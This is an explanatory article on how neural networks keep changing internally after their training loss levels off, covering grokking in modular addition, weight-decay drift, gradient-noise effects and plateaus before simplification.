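# Internal simplification during neural network training while the loss stays nearly flat

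## How a network can change while its loss stays flat

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, and the loss measures how far off the outputs still are. People often stop training when the loss levels off, but if training continues, the weights can keep changing, sometimes for much longer than the loss took to fall. In several well-studied cases, the network ends up simpler than it was when it first fit the examples. For instance, its weights are smaller, or fewer of its units respond to any given input. The loss curve alone does not show whether this has happened in a given run, or whether it made the network any better.

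### Weights, loss and training

Training loss is the average error on the examples used for training, and test loss is the average error on examples held out from training. A network that has merely memorized the training examples has a low training loss and a high test loss. A network generalizes when both losses are low.

Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps. At each step the training program works out the gradient, a list of slopes that gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, and moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction. The step size, or learning rate, scales that movement. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, which is cheaper and makes every step noisy. Many runs also use weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If λ is that fraction,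 η the step size and g the slope for a weight w, one step is

w ← (1 − λ)·w − η·g

Plain gradient descent stops where the gradient of the loss is zero. Weight decay still moves the weights there, and the noise in SGD usually does too.

### Many settings of the weights, one loss

Even a network with only two weights can change internally while its loss stays the same. Suppose the network computes f(x) = w₁·w₂·x and the correct output is always x. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give f(x) = x, so they have the same loss on any data, training or test. But the weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, is about 1.41 for (1, 1) and 2.06 for (2, 0.5).

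Every pair of weights whose product is 1 does equally well, and these pairs form a hyperbola. With squared error, and inputs whose average square is 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² and its slope in w₁ is 2(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂, which is zero everywhere on the hyperbola. Plain gradient descent therefore stops wherever it reaches the hyperbola. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained this model with SGD on noisy labels, and each run quickly reached the hyperbola and then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

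In larger networks the curve becomes a many-dimensional surface called the zero-loss manifold, the set of all weight settings that reach the minimum training loss. Each training example puts roughly one equation on the weights, so a network with more weights than examples has freedom left over. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) showed that with n weights and d examples the minima usually form a surface of n − d dimensions. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) spells out the theorem's conditions: the activation function (the nonlinear step) must be smooth, the loss must be squared error, and the data may need an arbitrarily small change. The popular ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kink, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any setting reaches zero loss, or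 that the surface is in one piece. The hyperbola above, for example, has two branches, and any path between them passes through higher loss. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), one extra neuron per layer is enough to join otherwise separate minima into a single manifold.

Different points on the manifold give the same outputs on the training examples but may give different outputs on other inputs. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a very small example. The model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the task is addition, and the only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit it perfectly. Training reached roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps. Almost no training loss was left, but these weights give 2 for 3 + 1. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved the model to about (1, 1), which adds any pair of numbers correctly.

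### Four situations that go by the name "flat"

That toy run is a case of grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The training loss stays near zero, with only tiny changes, while the test loss stays flat at a high value for a while and then falls. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) estimates that the slow phase starts at a time of about 1/λ, so it starts later when weight decay is weaker. The best-studied example is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learning modular addition.

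A large step size produces a different kind of plateau, in which the training loss stays well above zero. If the loss surface is a valley, a long step overshoots the floor and lands on the opposite wall. In a perfectly parabolic valley with curvature c, gradient descent converges when the step size is below 2/c and diverges when it is above. Real valleys are less regular, and in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) proved for a simple model that a range of step sizes keeps SGD bouncing between the walls, with the loss inside a fixed band. They then trained image classifiers with large steps and no weight decay. While the loss stayed roughly level, the share of distinct, active units in a late layer fell, typically to 10–20%, compared with 50–60% with small steps. In their basic setting on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, test error was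 35% with large steps and 60% with small ones. They leave open whether the sparser activations caused the better test results.

The loss in such a run is flat only on average, and part of it comes from the step size. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) splits the loss at a constant learning rate into the height of the valley floor plus a noise term proportional to that rate. This noise can obscure progress along the floor. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, found a related effect with an idealized form of Muon, an optimizer whose steps do not shorten as the gradient shrinks. The loss flipped between two levels for thousands of steps, and in some runs its average rose, while the network's sensitivity kept shifting toward the input directions that determine the right answer.

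Elsewhere "flat" means only that the test loss is improving slowly while some complexity measure falls. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered; lower means simpler. Up to step 40,000 the network learned most of the task and its LLC climbed steeply. What came after looks like this:

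| Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |

The last two rows look like a flat line on a plot scaled to the first drop. They matter more than they appear to, because the random noise in the answers, which no network can predict, has a variance of only 0.125.

The word "flat" applies most loosely to language-model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss falls quickly at first, then slowly and smoothly. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a language model of about 3 million weights, and its test loss fell in every one of the five stages they identified, by 0.34 even in the last. The local learning coefficient (LLC) rose in four of the five.

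Strictly speaking, the training loss is flat in grokking and the average loss is flat on the large-step plateau, but the loss in the other two situations is still falling. This matters for claims of simplification "at constant loss", because a network whose loss is falling is still learning its task, and a change inside it may be part of that learning.

### What it is that gets simpler

"Simplification" is as loose a term as "flat". It can refer to any of four things, each of which can change without the others: the weights, the activations (the hidden units' values for a given input), the circuits (the parts of a network that carry out identifiable computations), or the function from input to output.

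Moving from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) makes the weights smaller without changing the function. The size of the weights, however, depends on how they are stored. Arditi and colleagues write each layer as 1 plus a stored weight, so in their network the point (1, 1) has stored weights of (0, 0) and a weight norm of zero.

Hidden activations can also change while the output stays the same. In a two-layer linear network, the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations but not the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used this freedom to arrange a network's activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its output. They also showed that the same activations can serve different functions. However, among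 all the solutions with the smallest weight norm, the pattern of similarities between activations is unique, so in these networks shrinking the weight norm all the way to its minimum fixes this pattern.

Activations can also become simpler without the weights vanishing. Andriushchenko and colleagues fitted a curve through 12 points with a network of 100 ReLU units. During the plateau, the rank of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights, fell because some units had stopped responding to the data, although their weights had not gone to zero. In this case the function also became simpler, with fewer straight segments.

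Circuits are harder to classify, because one can form while a measure of complexity, the LLC, is falling. In the one stage where the language model's LLC fell, by 1.57, some of its attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) were learning to look back at the previous token. As the regression transformer's LLC dropped, many weights in its last normalization layer went to zero, and it came to read its answer from a handful of internal dimensions. It improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

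### Plateaus that end in a more complex network

The two-weight network has another flat region, near (0, 0). Both slopes are also zero at the origin, but the loss there is 1, its value for a network that always outputs zero. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A run that starts at (0.001, 0.001) escapes slowly because each slope is proportional to the other weight. Both weights can grow seventyfold, to 0.07, before the loss has dropped by 1%.

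Larger networks can pass a series of such points. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, showed that the best solution available to a narrow network reappears inside any wider one as a point where the gradient is zero, typically a saddle. A network that starts from small weights stays near one of these points while a new direction or unit grows exponentially from almost nothing. Then the loss drops, and the network settles near the next saddle with one more effective unit. Linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks, and attention models gain heads, so complexity increases with each plateau. Zhang and colleagues note that other starting weights give smooth loss curves instead, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that the Muon optimizer avoids these saddles. For realistic transformers, *Understanding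 AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the connection between such saddles and the specialization of attention heads as not yet fully established.

Sparse parity is the standard example of progress that doesn't show in the loss. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the network has to find. A network that has found two of three relevant bits predicts no better than one that has found none. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task and mostly saw a long stretch at chance level followed by a sudden drop in error. No run succeeded early in a million trials, which is evidence against blind search, since a blind search would sometimes succeed early by chance. At least in the cases they could analyze, the gradient contains a faint signal that is slightly stronger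 for the relevant bits, and this signal accumulates over many steps. The largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value grows during the plateau and distinguishes real learning from training on noise. They also proved that, as n increases, an idealized network spends nearly all the time before success with an error of 49% or more. When trained with weight decay on a small fixed set of examples, the networks could also grok, memorizing the examples first and generalizing later.

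Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, measured how useful a network's internal changes are while the loss is still flat. In one experiment, the match between the input directions the network used and the correct ones rose from 0.028 to 0.986, on a scale from 0 to 1, within 200 updates, while the loss stayed near its starting value. Refitting only the output layer at that point reduced the error to 0.455, compared with 0.829 for the same refit at the start.

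A network can become simpler and then more complex again within a single plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Early on, its activations at different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Then, while the loss still barely moved, attention shifted toward the right positions and the activations became less similar. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at only 0.6 and the network learned sooner. The same early rise in similarity also appears at the beginning of pretraining in Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models.

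A plateau near the optimum can also be followed by overfitting. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) follows a minimal network, trained on 100 samples, through an early plateau and a long, slow stretch near the optimum. On noisy data, the training error was flat during that stretch, as it is in grokking, but the network then moved to a solution that fits the noise. A flat loss therefore does not show whether the network is becoming simpler or more complex, which has to be measured separately in the weights, activations or circuits.

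## The best-understood example: a small transformer learning modular addition

The idea that a network can become simpler after its training loss levels off comes largely from one experiment. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, worked out the algorithm it had learned, and then used that algorithm to examine earlier stages of the same run.

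### The task and the training run

The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number has its own arbitrary input symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

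The network has a single transformer layer. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers, four attention heads combine the vectors for the two inputs, and a block of 512 ReLU units processes the result. The network outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. Its answer is the one with the highest logit, and the loss is low when the correct answer's logit is far above the others.

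Every training step used the whole training set. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1. The optimizer, AdamW, multiplies the two, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until roughly step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. This delayed rise, called grokking, happened with all five random seeds.

### How the network adds

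The learned algorithm treats numbers as angles, like the hours on a clock. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each hour is 30°, which puts 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. The network would compute 10 + 3 in three steps.

1. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle: (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. The attention heads and ReLU units combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two trigonometric identities:
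   - cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866
   - sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = (−0.866) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5
3. The output layer compares this point with the angle C of every possible answer, using cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C. For the answer 1, at 30°, the score is 0.866 · 0.866 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 1. For the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, it is −1.

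This method scores the neighbouring answers, 12 and 2, almost as high as the correct one, at 0.866 each. Repeating the calculation at another frequency fixes this. At frequency 5, each hour is 150° instead of 30°. The correct answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.866. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other, which widens the lead from 0.134 to 1.

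With 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies. The main run used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. Runs with other seeds ended up with three or four, and the set differed each time.

To check this account, the researchers treated the logits as a sum of waves, one set for each frequency, and deleted some of the waves. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

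### Restricted and excluded loss

The same deletions can be applied to a network saved partway through training. Nanda and colleagues define two measures this way:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the logits. It is low if the trigonometric circuit works by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing. It is low if the network can still get the training examples right by other means, which here means memorization. A memorizing solution should be spread over all the frequencies, so losing five of them does it little harm.

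These two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | barely moves | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves stay nearly flat for 8,000 steps, but the excluded loss rises, which means that the network's correct answers on the training examples depend more and more on the key frequencies. The trigonometric circuit is already present before test accuracy jumps, but on unseen pairs the memorizing part still adds large wrong scores that outweigh the circuit's correct ones. When Nanda and colleagues removed those wrong scores by keeping only the key frequencies, accuracy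 rose earlier than in the whole network.

Cleanup removes the memorizing part. This greatly improves predictions on unseen pairs but barely changes those on the training examples, which both circuits get right. The sum of squared weights, which fell gently during circuit formation, now falls steeply. The network also becomes sparser in frequency. Nanda and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient rose slowly until cleanup and then sharply.

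So whether simplification came before generalization depends on the measure, even within this one run. The weight norm was falling thousands of steps before test accuracy jumped, but most of the gain in frequency sparsity came at the same time as the jump.

Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay. Without weight decay or some other method of discouraging overfitting (regularization), their networks never grokked, and the excluded loss never rose. Grokking also depended on the amount of training data. The networks grokked when trained on 30–50% of the pairs, generalized at once with 60% or more, and had not generalized after 40,000 steps with 20% or less.

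Some of Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized without becoming sparse in frequency, which complicates the link between sparsity and generalization. These networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, instead of weight decay. With half the units off at a time, they reached more than 99.95% test accuracy, although the Gini coefficient of their embeddings was only 0.20–0.26. Networks trained with weight decay on addition modulo 109, a nearly identical task, had values of 0.68–0.78. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the dropout runs may have needed more training, and that dropout requires redundancy.

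### Why the generalizing circuit wins

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that when both circuits fit the training examples, training favours the more efficient one. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm.

A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so training gradually strengthens it at the expense of a less efficient one. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn, the result is grokking.

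Varma and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent could adjust only the strength of each table. When the correct table needed less weight norm than the other but was strengthened more slowly at first, the test loss fell after a delay. When the correct table needed more weight norm, the test loss never fell. When gradient descent strengthened both tables at the same speed, there was no delay.

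The theory also implies that a memorizing circuit needs more weight norm as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new example, while a circuit that adds correctly does not. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough real data that the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of their logits. When they compared networks with equally large logits, the weight norm rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed level in the generalizing ones, though the results varied a lot between seeds.

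There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing requires smaller weights than generalizing. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a subset smaller than this, it should go back to memorizing, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. Although the networks saw no new examples and training accuracy stayed at 100%, test accuracy collapsed for those trained on the smaller subsets. The change was sharp and came at the same subset size whether weight decay was strong or weak, as the theory predicts. They also saw ungrokking on many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried.

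Ungrokking shows that a smaller weight norm is an unreliable sign of better generalization when monitoring a training run. On a small dataset, the memorizing circuit needs smaller weights than the generalizing one, so the same pressure toward small weights makes the network worse on new inputs.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture of both. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. One run, chosen as an illustration, stayed near 55% for ten million steps, then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that it had found a more efficient circuit. These runs also showed that the critical size isn't fixed. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70%, while networks that had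 already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800–1,000 pairs.

The biggest gap in the theory is that it relies on weight decay, but other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself may also push the network toward efficient circuits, though more weakly. Other evidence suggests that weight norm isn't the full explanation. According to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Golechha (2024) found grokking outside the range of weight norms that an earlier theory had tied to generalization, and found that activation sparsity and weight entropy tracked generalization better.

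### Sparse and dense subnetworks

The two circuits in modular addition share the same units, and separating them requires a Fourier transform. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found a split that is visible in the individual units of a network trained on sparse parity. Each input had 40 bits, three of them relevant. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained on 1,000 examples.

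Their measure of circuit sparsity works by pruning:

1. Rank the hidden units by the norm of their incoming weights.
2. Delete units, starting with the smallest.
3. Find the smallest number of remaining units that still gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set.

Merrill and colleagues call this number the effective sparsity, although a lower value means a sparser network. It fell by orders of magnitude at the same time as the test loss. The final subnetwork had 6 units in three runs and 8 in the other two.

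These sizes hint at the algorithm. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so eight units can recognize one combination each, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant that needs only six. The networks became much simpler during training, but none of the runs reached an even simpler solution that uses four units.

Shortly before test accuracy jumped, the weights of the units that would form the sparse subnetwork began to grow rapidly, while those of the other units slowly decayed. A total weight norm would have combined these two changes into one number. After the jump, the sparse subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's predictions.

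Effective sparsity has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the algorithm and no inputs beyond the training set. But its ranking of units ignores outgoing weights, so doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones moves the unit up the ranking without changing the network's function. Effective sparsity also depends on the chosen inputs, and a larger or more varied set can raise it but not lower it.

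Merrill and colleagues also questioned whether "memorization" is the right name for the early phase. Their transformer trained on modular addition already had above-chance test accuracy before grokking. That accuracy matched the share of test pairs that appeared in reverse order in the training set, as if a network that had seen 3 + 5 could also answer 5 + 3. On modular division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

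### What later experiments changed

More recent work supports the broad pattern better than the details. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) covers many settings for modular addition and division. It defines the memorization step as the first step with training accuracy above 99%, and grokking onset as the first with test accuracy above 95%. The gap between them ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. At grokking onset, the median weight norm was 0.42 of its value at the memorization step.

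However, the weight norm does not always fall while the network starts to generalize. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 23 and saw two stages of generalization after memorization. In the first stage, the test loss dropped sharply and each unit came to rely more on a single frequency, so the network was getting simpler by frequency sparsity even though its growing weight norm indicated more complexity. Weight decay became the dominant influence only at around step 10,000, and test accuracy then rose slowly to 100%.

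A network can also learn every available frequency instead of only a few. When He and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs, each unit came to represent one frequency, but together the 512 units covered all 11 possible for this task. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to roughly the logarithm of the modulus.

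Grokking also simplifies much deeper networks, at least on modular arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer and compared it at four points in training. At step 1,000, when it had memorized the examples, the attention heads that affected its answers were scattered across all the layers. By step 100,000 they were concentrated in the early and late layers, and skipping the attention heads in layers 16–31 hardly changed its accuracy. The complexity of the weights, estimated from how compressible they were, also fell during grokking. The estimate used only the rank order of the weights within each layer, so shrinking them all equally would not have lowered it.

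The link between a new circuit and grokking looks weaker on a language-like task. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require combining two facts, such as where a book's author was born. Grokked and non-grokked networks used the same internal path on questions built from familiar kinds of combinations. High accuracy on unseen cases and the formation of a particular path could each occur without the other. In modular addition, by contrast, the path was new and its completion led to the jump in accuracy.

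### The algorithm has to be known first

Restricted and excluded loss depend on a correct description of the algorithm, and researchers have disputed that description even for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a similar transformer with fixed attention. It averaged the two points on the circle and computed the answer from the position of the midpoint, a method they named Pizza, rather than adding the angles as the Clock method does. In their main example, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits that came from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

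Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that, for a given frequency, the inputs to the ReLU units formed the same filled disc in the "Clock" network as in the "Pizza" network, and concluded that the pure Clock form doesn't arise in practice. The circles and frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' account still hold, but its middle step may not.

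In a Pizza network, the strength of the correct answer also depends on the difference between the two inputs. Restricted loss keeps only waves that depend on their sum, so it would discard part of the working circuit along with the noise. The risk of basing a measure on the wrong mechanism is greater on other tasks. McCracken and colleagues report that one group extended the trigonometric algorithm to the composition of permutations, but another group examined networks trained in the same way and found a different mechanism.

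Nanda and colleagues also took the key frequencies from the finished network, so these aren't available while a run is in progress. They mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the highest, but that still assumes that waves are the right way to break up the computation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises the same objection to theories of how this circuit forms, arguing that showing waves can represent modular addition doesn't explain why training produces them.

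The memorizing circuit is even harder to measure, because nobody has described its algorithm. Varma and colleagues could only define it as what remains after subtracting the trigonometric part from the logits. They warn that this tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit and underestimate the memorizing one, since both give high scores to the same correct answers on the training examples.

Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one small network, and that it gives no way to predict when the jump will come. They call for automated analysis and measures that don't depend on the task for larger models.

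## Why weights keep changing after the loss stops falling

In the modular-addition network, weight decay kept shrinking the weights long after the training loss had levelled off. Weights can also keep moving because SGD is noisy, or because its steps are too large for the network to settle. These three effects lower different quantities at different speeds, so they can lead to different kinds of simplicity. In the table, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

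| Force | What it lowers | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | The weight norm | About 1/(ηλ) steps |
| Noisy gradients with small steps | The average squared gradient of a batch | About 1/η² steps |
| Large steps | In experiments, the number of distinct active units | Most of the plateau; less time if the plateau's loss is higher |

### Weight decay: a slow drift toward smaller weights

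*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* treats training as a smooth path, with time equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If F is the training loss and ∇F its gradient, the weights w follow

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

The theorem describes this path as λ approaches zero. At first the loss gradient is much larger than λw, so the weights move almost exactly as they would without weight decay, until they reach a connected set of points where the gradient is zero. From a time of about 1/λ, they drift along that set in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. On a slower clock, s = λt, the drift is

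dw/ds = −P(w)·w

where P(w) keeps the part of a vector that points along the set and removes the rest.

The model that learned to add from the single example 1 + 1 = 2 shows where P comes from. Its zero-loss set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. At (0, 2), weight decay pulls the weights toward the origin, in the direction (0, −2). This pull is the sum of (1, −1), which runs along the line, and (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Leaving the line raises the loss, so the loss gradient cancels the perpendicular part. The part along the line moves the weights toward (1, 1), where the pull is entirely perpendicular and the drift stops. About 37% of the distance to (1, 1) remains after a time of 1/λ, and 2% after 4/λ.

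*The Geometry of Grokking* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It proves that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the weights approach it, so the gradient can hold the weights near the set but can't move them along it. The paper also compares its predicted update direction with the actual updates of small networks learning modular addition. The two matched best while the networks were beginning to generalize.

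AdamW's weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, or 0.1% with the settings Nanda and colleagues used (η = 0.001 and λ = 1). If the loss gradient doesn't counteract this decay, 37% of a weight is left after 1,000 steps and about 2% after 4,000. Their circuit-formation phase lasted 8,000 steps, enough for decay alone to shrink a weight to 0.03% of its size, so the gradient must have been counteracting the decay of the memorizing weights for much of that time. At η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, shrinking a weight to 2% would take about 130,000 steps instead of 4,000. A run with weak weight decay can therefore look finished long before the drift has any visible effect.

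The kind of simplicity the drift produces depends on how the weights define the function. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* reports an experiment in which the model, a product UVᵀ of two 20 × 10 matrices, had to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. The model fitted the known entries by about time 1 but predicted the missing ones poorly. From about time 100, all but three of the product's singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) began to shrink toward zero, and by about time 10,000 the product matched the hidden matrix. This happened because the smallest possible value of ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² for a given product is twice the sum of the product's singular values. Lowering the weight norm therefore lowers that sum, which favours a low rank. In another experiment, a network of 100 ReLU units fitted 10 points from a curve with three kinks, and the same drift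 led to a function with few kinks.

The theorem has some limits that matter in practice:

- It assumes a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks, although the ReLU experiment behaved as predicted.
- It assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. In classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, they grow forever once the network gets every training example right, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the modular-addition transformer.
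- The drift ends where no small move along the set lowers the norm, which may not be the smallest norm overall.
- The result concerns only the path of the weights. Whether the smaller weights generalize better depends on the task, as ungrokking showed.

### Gradient noise: a second drift, without weight decay

SGD takes steps of finite length, each computed from a small batch of examples. These two facts were enough to move the weights along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 in the two-weight network from the first section. Arditi and colleagues explain the drift by adding a correction called the entropic term to the loss.

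The correction starts from the difference between a smooth path and a straight step. Let g be the gradient at the current weights θ, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes nearby. Following the smooth path for a time η leads to approximately

θ − ηg + (η²/2)·Hg

One step of gradient descent leads to θ − ηg, without the smooth path's extra term (η²/2)Hg. If we add a penalty c‖g‖² to the loss, its gradient is 2c·Hg, so following it for a time η moves the weights by −2cη·Hg. This cancels the extra term when c = η/4. Gradient descent on the original loss therefore behaves much like a smooth path on the loss plus (η/4)‖g‖².

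SGD follows the gradient of a different batch at each step, so the same correction applies to each batch. Averaging it over batches gives the entropic loss:

L(θ) + (η/4)·E‖∇ℓ_B(θ)‖²

Here L is the population loss (the average over all possible data), ℓ_B is the loss on a random batch of B examples, and E is the average over batches. Where the gradient of L is zero, only batch noise contributes to the penalty, which equals η/(4B) times the average squared gradient of a single example. A larger step size η or a smaller batch makes the penalty stronger.

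In the two-weight network, the output is w₁w₂x and the label is x + ε, where the input x and the noise ε both have a variance of 1. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the network's only error is the noise, so the population loss is 1 everywhere. But for a single example the slopes are −2εw₂x in w₁ and −2εw₁x in w₂. Squaring them, adding them and averaging gives 4(w₁² + w₂²), which does vary along the curve:

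| Weights | Population loss | Average squared gradient | Entropic term (η = 0.01, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 17 | 0.0425 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 8 | 0.02 |

The entropic loss is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two points where the runs ended up.

In the example, this force is absent when the labels are clean. ε is then zero, so both slopes are zero for every example and SGD stops wherever it reaches the curve. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) makes the same point for larger models. Ordinary minibatch SGD that starts at a poor solution with zero training loss stays there. So batch noise alone can't explain a later simplification in a run that fits clean labels exactly.

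#### The drift can end away from the smallest weights

Noise and weight decay favour the same point in the two-weight example, but Arditi and colleagues found that they don't always do so. They replaced each weight with a 16 × 16 matrix, so the network had to learn two matrices whose product is the identity. When the label noise was equally strong in every direction, each matrix ended up close to a rotation, which could be far from the identity. Adding weight decay brought both matrices close to the identity.

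When the noise was stronger in some directions than in others, the first matrix stretched its inputs unevenly. Its singular values were proportional to the fourth root of the noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the variance had a singular value twice as large. Weight decay reduced this unevenness, but according to the theory no finite amount removes it. In a network of three matrices, only the first and last had uneven singular values.

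The way the weights are stored also affects which solution SGD reaches, even when the network can represent exactly the same functions. In these networks each layer is the identity plus a stored matrix. When Arditi and colleagues stored that matrix as a product of two others, A and B, the product shrank to zero without any weight decay, even with uneven noise. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, and the gradient for B contains A, so the noise disappears only if both are zero. The product also shrank to zero in versions with ReLU units.

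These predictions closely matched the main experiments, which used fresh examples at every step and a constant learning rate. Some experiments with more complicated inputs deviated from the predictions. Arditi and colleagues don't prove that SGD always reaches the minimum of the entropic loss, and they leave momentum, Adam and changing learning rates to future work.

#### Noisy labels and flat regions

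When the noise comes from the labels and the loss is squared error, the average squared gradient is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss surface's curvatures in all directions. In the two-weight example, this trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which equals 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and 4 at (1, 1). Label noise therefore drives the weights toward flatter regions of the zero-loss set.

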